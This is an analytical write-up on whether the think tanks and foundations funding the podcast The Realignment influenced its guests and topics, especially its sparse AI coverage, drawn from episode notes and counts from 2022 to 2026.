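None of the 15 episodes was mainly about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Pethokoukis came closest, but he raised fears of a "technopocalypse" to argue for optimism despite them. The notes for Louie's episode list balancing the "promise and peril" of new technologies in general as a topic.

The omission stands out because the subject became front-page news in 2023. That May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kosloff was also willing to cover grim topics. In early 2024 he interviewed Sarah Scoles about America's nuclear arsenal and Annie Jacobsen about the first minutes of a nuclear war.

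This counts against the idea that FAI's AI program was steering the show. FAI had money from Open Philanthropy for AI safety work, and Hammond was writing about existential risk by September. If the program's priorities had shaped the podcast, there would probably have been at least one interview on the subject. Hosts and guests may still have discussed it in passing, or in a question-and-answer episode with no description.

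### FAI staff as guests

FAI's people do not recur as guests. The show's notes for the two years from September 2022 list no interview with Hammond or Graves. Hammond would have been easy to book, since he published *AI and Leviathan* while every interview's notes included the FAI link and the show was interviewing authors of new work several times a week.

Graves had appeared in the third episode, in 2019, but that interview came before the collaboration and was how Kosloff first got to know the Lincoln Network.

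Two other FAI fellows appeared on the show. The Realignment's notes for 22 September 2022 describe Geoffrey Cain as a senior fellow at the Lincoln Network and link to his Senate testimony on its website. Cain, who had written a book on surveillance in China, came to discuss whether the government should ban TikTok. Jon Askonas, a politics professor and FAI senior fellow, was on the reposted Dynamist episode about Vance. Emmet Penney, who took over FAI's energy program in 2026, was a guest in April 2023, but the show introduced him as the editor of an energy newsletter. Neither Cain nor Askonas was there mainly to talk about AI, and two fellows in two years are too few to be a pattern.

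A better example of a backer getting airtime is Kosloff's interview on 27 July 2023 with Larry Kramer, president of the Hewlett Foundation, though it was about what should replace neoliberal economics, not AI. A 2021 Hewlett grant had helped pay for the podcast to encourage that kind of discussion. The show notes give Kramer's title but don't mention the grant. Kosloff may have mentioned it on air.

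Guest lists can show only one kind of influence, though. Kosloff was an FAI media fellow, so someone from FAI was asking the questions in nearly every interview. His colleagues could have suggested topics or shaped his interests without appearing on the show, and the show notes would look the same.

FAI had another outlet for its AI staff, The Dynamist, which was a better source for their views than The Realignment. In 2025, Hammond appeared on it with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk.

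## How has the show covered AI since the FAI credit disappeared in 2024?

The show has covered AI only occasionally since the FAI link disappeared, and usually as one topic among several. It released 108 episodes between 19 September 2024, two days after the last interview with the link, and 3 June 2026. Five of them count as AI episodes under the same rule as before. Two were among the 72 released before the September 2025 move to Niskanen, and three were among the 36 released after it.

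| Date | Guest | AI in the title or notes | Visible FAI or Niskanen role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mar 2025 | George P. Bush | AI's effect on elections | "FAI Presents" |
| 15 May 2025 | John Cassidy | The coming AI disruption | None |
| 6 Jan 2026 | George Dougherty | Robotics and AI in war | Link to a Niskanen program |
| 22 Jan 2026 | Brink Lindsey | AI's challenges and opportunities | Guest is a Niskanen executive |
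| 26 May 2026 | Rep. Josh Harder | Energy demand in the AI era | None |

The share of episodes about AI rose from one in 36 to one in 12 after the move, but I wouldn't read much into numbers this small.

If the five had been spread at random among the 108 episodes, at least three would have come after the move about 20% of the time.

The bigger change in AI coverage came before the FAI link disappeared. The show released 12 AI episodes in 2023 and only three in the first eight and a half months of 2024, when its interviews still had the link, so the rate fell by about two-thirds. The most likely reason is that 2023 was ChatGPT's first full year, when the hosts of nearly every politics show wanted to talk about AI. The Realignment was also releasing fewer episodes overall. Its listing has 151 for 2022 and 16 for the first months of 2026.

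The count may miss AI discussion in nine of the 108 episodes because their notes contain only links. One of these is the economics writer Noah Smith's December 2024 preview of the coming year in politics, where AI could easily have come up. The count also stops at 3 June 2026, the date of the newest episode in The Realignment's latest available listing, so it leaves out any later AI episodes.

### What the guests discussed

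Only the interview with Dougherty, who wrote *Beast in the Machine*, a book on how robotics and AI will change war, was mainly about AI. According to The Realignment's notes, he compares the change to the mechanization of armies a century ago and thinks the talk about drones misses what matters most, which he calls "universal precision". Guided weapons have existed for decades, but they were usually too expensive to use on every target. Presumably, cheap robots would let an army aim nearly every shot precisely. Dougherty estimates that this would increase lethality 100 to 1,000 times.

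Such a wide range suggests a rough estimate, and the real gain would depend on how well jamming, decoys and other defenses kept up. He and Kosloff also discussed which of today's weapons might be equivalent to the Second World War battleship, and why small states and armed groups are innovating faster than the United States. The risk of an enemy having better robots is as close as any of the five episodes comes to discussing AI as a danger.

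Lindsey, a senior vice president at Niskanen, came on to discuss *The Permanent Problem*, his book about why mass prosperity hasn't led to mass flourishing. Most of the topics listed in the notes concern his move away from libertarianism and the loss of public faith in liberal democratic capitalism, and AI is listed last.

Cassidy, a *New Yorker* writer, had published a history of capitalism's critics that runs from the Industrial Revolution to AI. The Realignment's notes list "the coming AI disruption" alongside trade policy, globalization and the tension between technology and democracy. Harder, a Democratic congressman who spoke about the bipartisan Build America Caucus, saw AI as one more reason the country needs to build, because data centers need electricity.

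The Bush interview is unlike the others. Bush, a former Texas land commissioner, mostly discussed Latino voters and the state's move to the right, and AI's effect on elections was a side topic. FAI's name was in the title six months after the link had gone, so listeners could still see some connection in March 2025. But Kosloff seems to have chosen the subject himself. According to The Realignment's notes, he had talked about an idea for a book on Texas in a question-and-answer episode 11 months earlier.

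None of the five is mainly about catastrophic risk, AI regulation or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Kosloff may have raised any of these topics in conversation. He had discussed AI regulation as a guest on Hidden Forces, so he evidently had some interest in it.

### Abundance and the missing liberal story

The abundance agenda took up far more of the show's time. About three in ten episodes include the word "abundance" in their title or notes, and that share hardly changed with the move.

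| | 19 Sep 2024 to 28 Aug 2025 | 11 Sep 2025 to 3 Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 72 | 36 |
| AI episodes | 2 | 3 |
| Episodes naming abundance | 22 | 10 |
| Episodes with Steve Teles | 11 | 4 |

These conversations were mostly about housing, energy, infrastructure and why government struggles to build things. Ezra Klein appeared on the show in March 2025 to discuss *Abundance*, the book he wrote with Derek Thompson. Kosloff also gave time to the agenda's critics, including people from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, who worry that it neglects corporate power.

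The show still covered technology, and AI could have fit into these discussions, but they focused more on electricity and factories than on AI models. At a conference in June 2025, Kosloff, Thompson and Representative Jake Auchincloss talked about extending the abundance debate from housing to technology and progress. According to The Realignment's notes, Noah Smith and the appliance entrepreneur Sam D'Amico argued that August that batteries, motors and power electronics would remake everything from kitchens to warfare, and that China had taken the lead.

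The show's turn to abundance did not take it away from FAI either, since FAI had helped host the Abundance 2024 conference. In an August 2025 paper that he discussed on the show, Teles identified six varieties of abundance, from "Cascadian" to "Dark". He compared the movement to the Progressives of a century ago, whose ideas suited politicians as different as Theodore Roosevelt and Herbert Hoover. A movement that broad can include both of Kosloff's think tanks.

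Kosloff's other main subject, especially after the move, was what liberals should say to the country. In February 2026 the show released a reading of his essay "The Missing Liberal Story", which argues that liberalism's most urgent task is to find a story that appeals to voters. The writer Danielle Lee Tomson appeared three times that season to discuss related ideas, including the gap between what people expect from life and what they get. Other guests argued about whether Democrats should become more moderate or more populist. Kosloff ended the season in April by calling for left-liberal "fusion".

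### Defense technology stayed

The clearest holdover from the FAI years is the interview on 24 March 2026 with Madeline Hart, co-founder of Palantir's publication *First Breakfast*. She had co-written *Mobilization* with Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive and the first guest in the FAI-funded series from the Reagan defense forum. Like Sankar in 2023, Hart traced the defense industry's problems to its consolidation after the Cold War. She argued that rebuilding the industry could deter a third world war.

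So Kosloff was still interested in this argument more than two years later, when a different think tank was backing the show. FAI may have helped indirectly, since its trip put him in a room with Sankar, but he didn't need FAI's money to book Sankar's co-author. The notes for Hart's interview don't mention AI, so the count excludes it.

In November 2025 Kosloff also debated two guests from the other side, William Hartung and Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, which favors military restraint. Their book, *Trillion Dollar War Machine*, blames runaway Pentagon spending for drawing the United States into foreign wars. Nobody with similar views had appeared in the Reagan forum series.

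### Steve Teles and the order of events

Teles's appearances help test whether a backer's people get on the show because of the backing. His monthly conversations with Kosloff were under way by October 2024, almost a year before the move. He had also appeared twice that June, when the FAI link was still in the show's notes. The notes for the first of those episodes say he "returns", so he had been on the show at least once before.

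Teles was on the show 13 times from June 2024 until the move and four times in the nearly nine months after it, which is a lower monthly rate and a slightly smaller share of episodes. He was already appearing before the move, so Niskanen didn't need it to get him on the show.

Two of his Niskanen colleagues, Geoffrey Kabaservice and Matt Grossmann, also appeared in August and September 2024. Niskanen people thus made four appearances in a little over three months, all with FAI's name in the notes, while two FAI fellows appeared in the two years to September 2024. FAI's Jon Askonas returned in February 2025 to discuss the right's new technology agenda, but the link had gone by then.

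The simplest explanation is that Kosloff became interested in abundance, kept inviting people who wrote about it onto the show, and then went to work with them. His tie to the Lincoln Network had also begun with an interview. The same seems to have happened with the States Forum, a group that wants to rebuild liberalism from the states up. Its co-founder Daniel Squadron was a guest in August 2025, and its journal published an essay by Kosloff the following winter.

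Niskanen could still have influenced the show. Teles made five of his 13 appearances between late May and the end of August 2025, when he and Kosloff may already have been discussing the move. But the order of events shows that a match between a backer's interests and the show's guests is weak evidence that the backer chose them.

### Kosloff's other jobs

Kosloff had several other reasons to interview people about defense and technology. He could use one interview for both The Realignment and his Hudson podcast, *Arsenal of Democracy*, as he did with a crossover released in July 2024 with Raj Shah, a former head of the Pentagon unit that works with Silicon Valley. He also worked on *Horns of a Dilemma*, a national security podcast from the University of Texas at Austin.

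In April 2025 he introduced listeners to another podcast, *Endless Frontiers*, which he worked on as executive producer. The first episode was about competition with China, rebuilding American industry and defense reform. These shows may have kept up his interest in technology, but they also gave him another place to run such interviews, so some of the apparent loss of interest on The Realignment could just reflect interviews moving to other shows.

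Kosloff's role at America's Frontier Fund raises a more awkward question, because the fund's chief executive, Gilman Louie, was a guest on the show on 2 November 2023. According to The Realignment's notes, the episode covered the fund's investments in advanced manufacturing, AI and energy, how the United States could out-innovate China, and what founders and scientists need to build companies around difficult new technologies.

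It isn't clear when Kosloff's role began. If he already had it when he interviewed Louie, he was interviewing an employer about its business, which would explain the booking better than FAI's sponsorship does. If it came later, Louie is another guest whose organization Kosloff went on to join. The notes don't mention a tie, which slightly favors a later start, but they didn't mention the Hewlett grant either.

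### New books and the 2024 election

Cassidy, Dougherty, Lindsey and Hart each had a book to promote, but Kosloff still had to decide which authors to invite. Publishers were bringing out plenty of books about AI in these years, and he seems to have preferred books about political ideas, American history and foreign policy.

The show's turn to abundance was under way by June 2024, five months before the election, so the election can't have started it. But the election helps explain why the show then spent so much time on Democratic factions, since the party's future was a bigger story than AI for a podcast about political realignment. In the two weeks after Trump's victory, Kosloff recorded an episode with Teles on why the Democrats lost and interviewed Representatives Ro Khanna and Jake Auchincloss about where the party should go next.

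The election may also have made FAI a worse fit for Kosloff. FAI was still courting the center-right, while he was working on how liberals could win back the country. Their political interests had diverged, which could explain both the new subjects and the new think tank without either causing the other.
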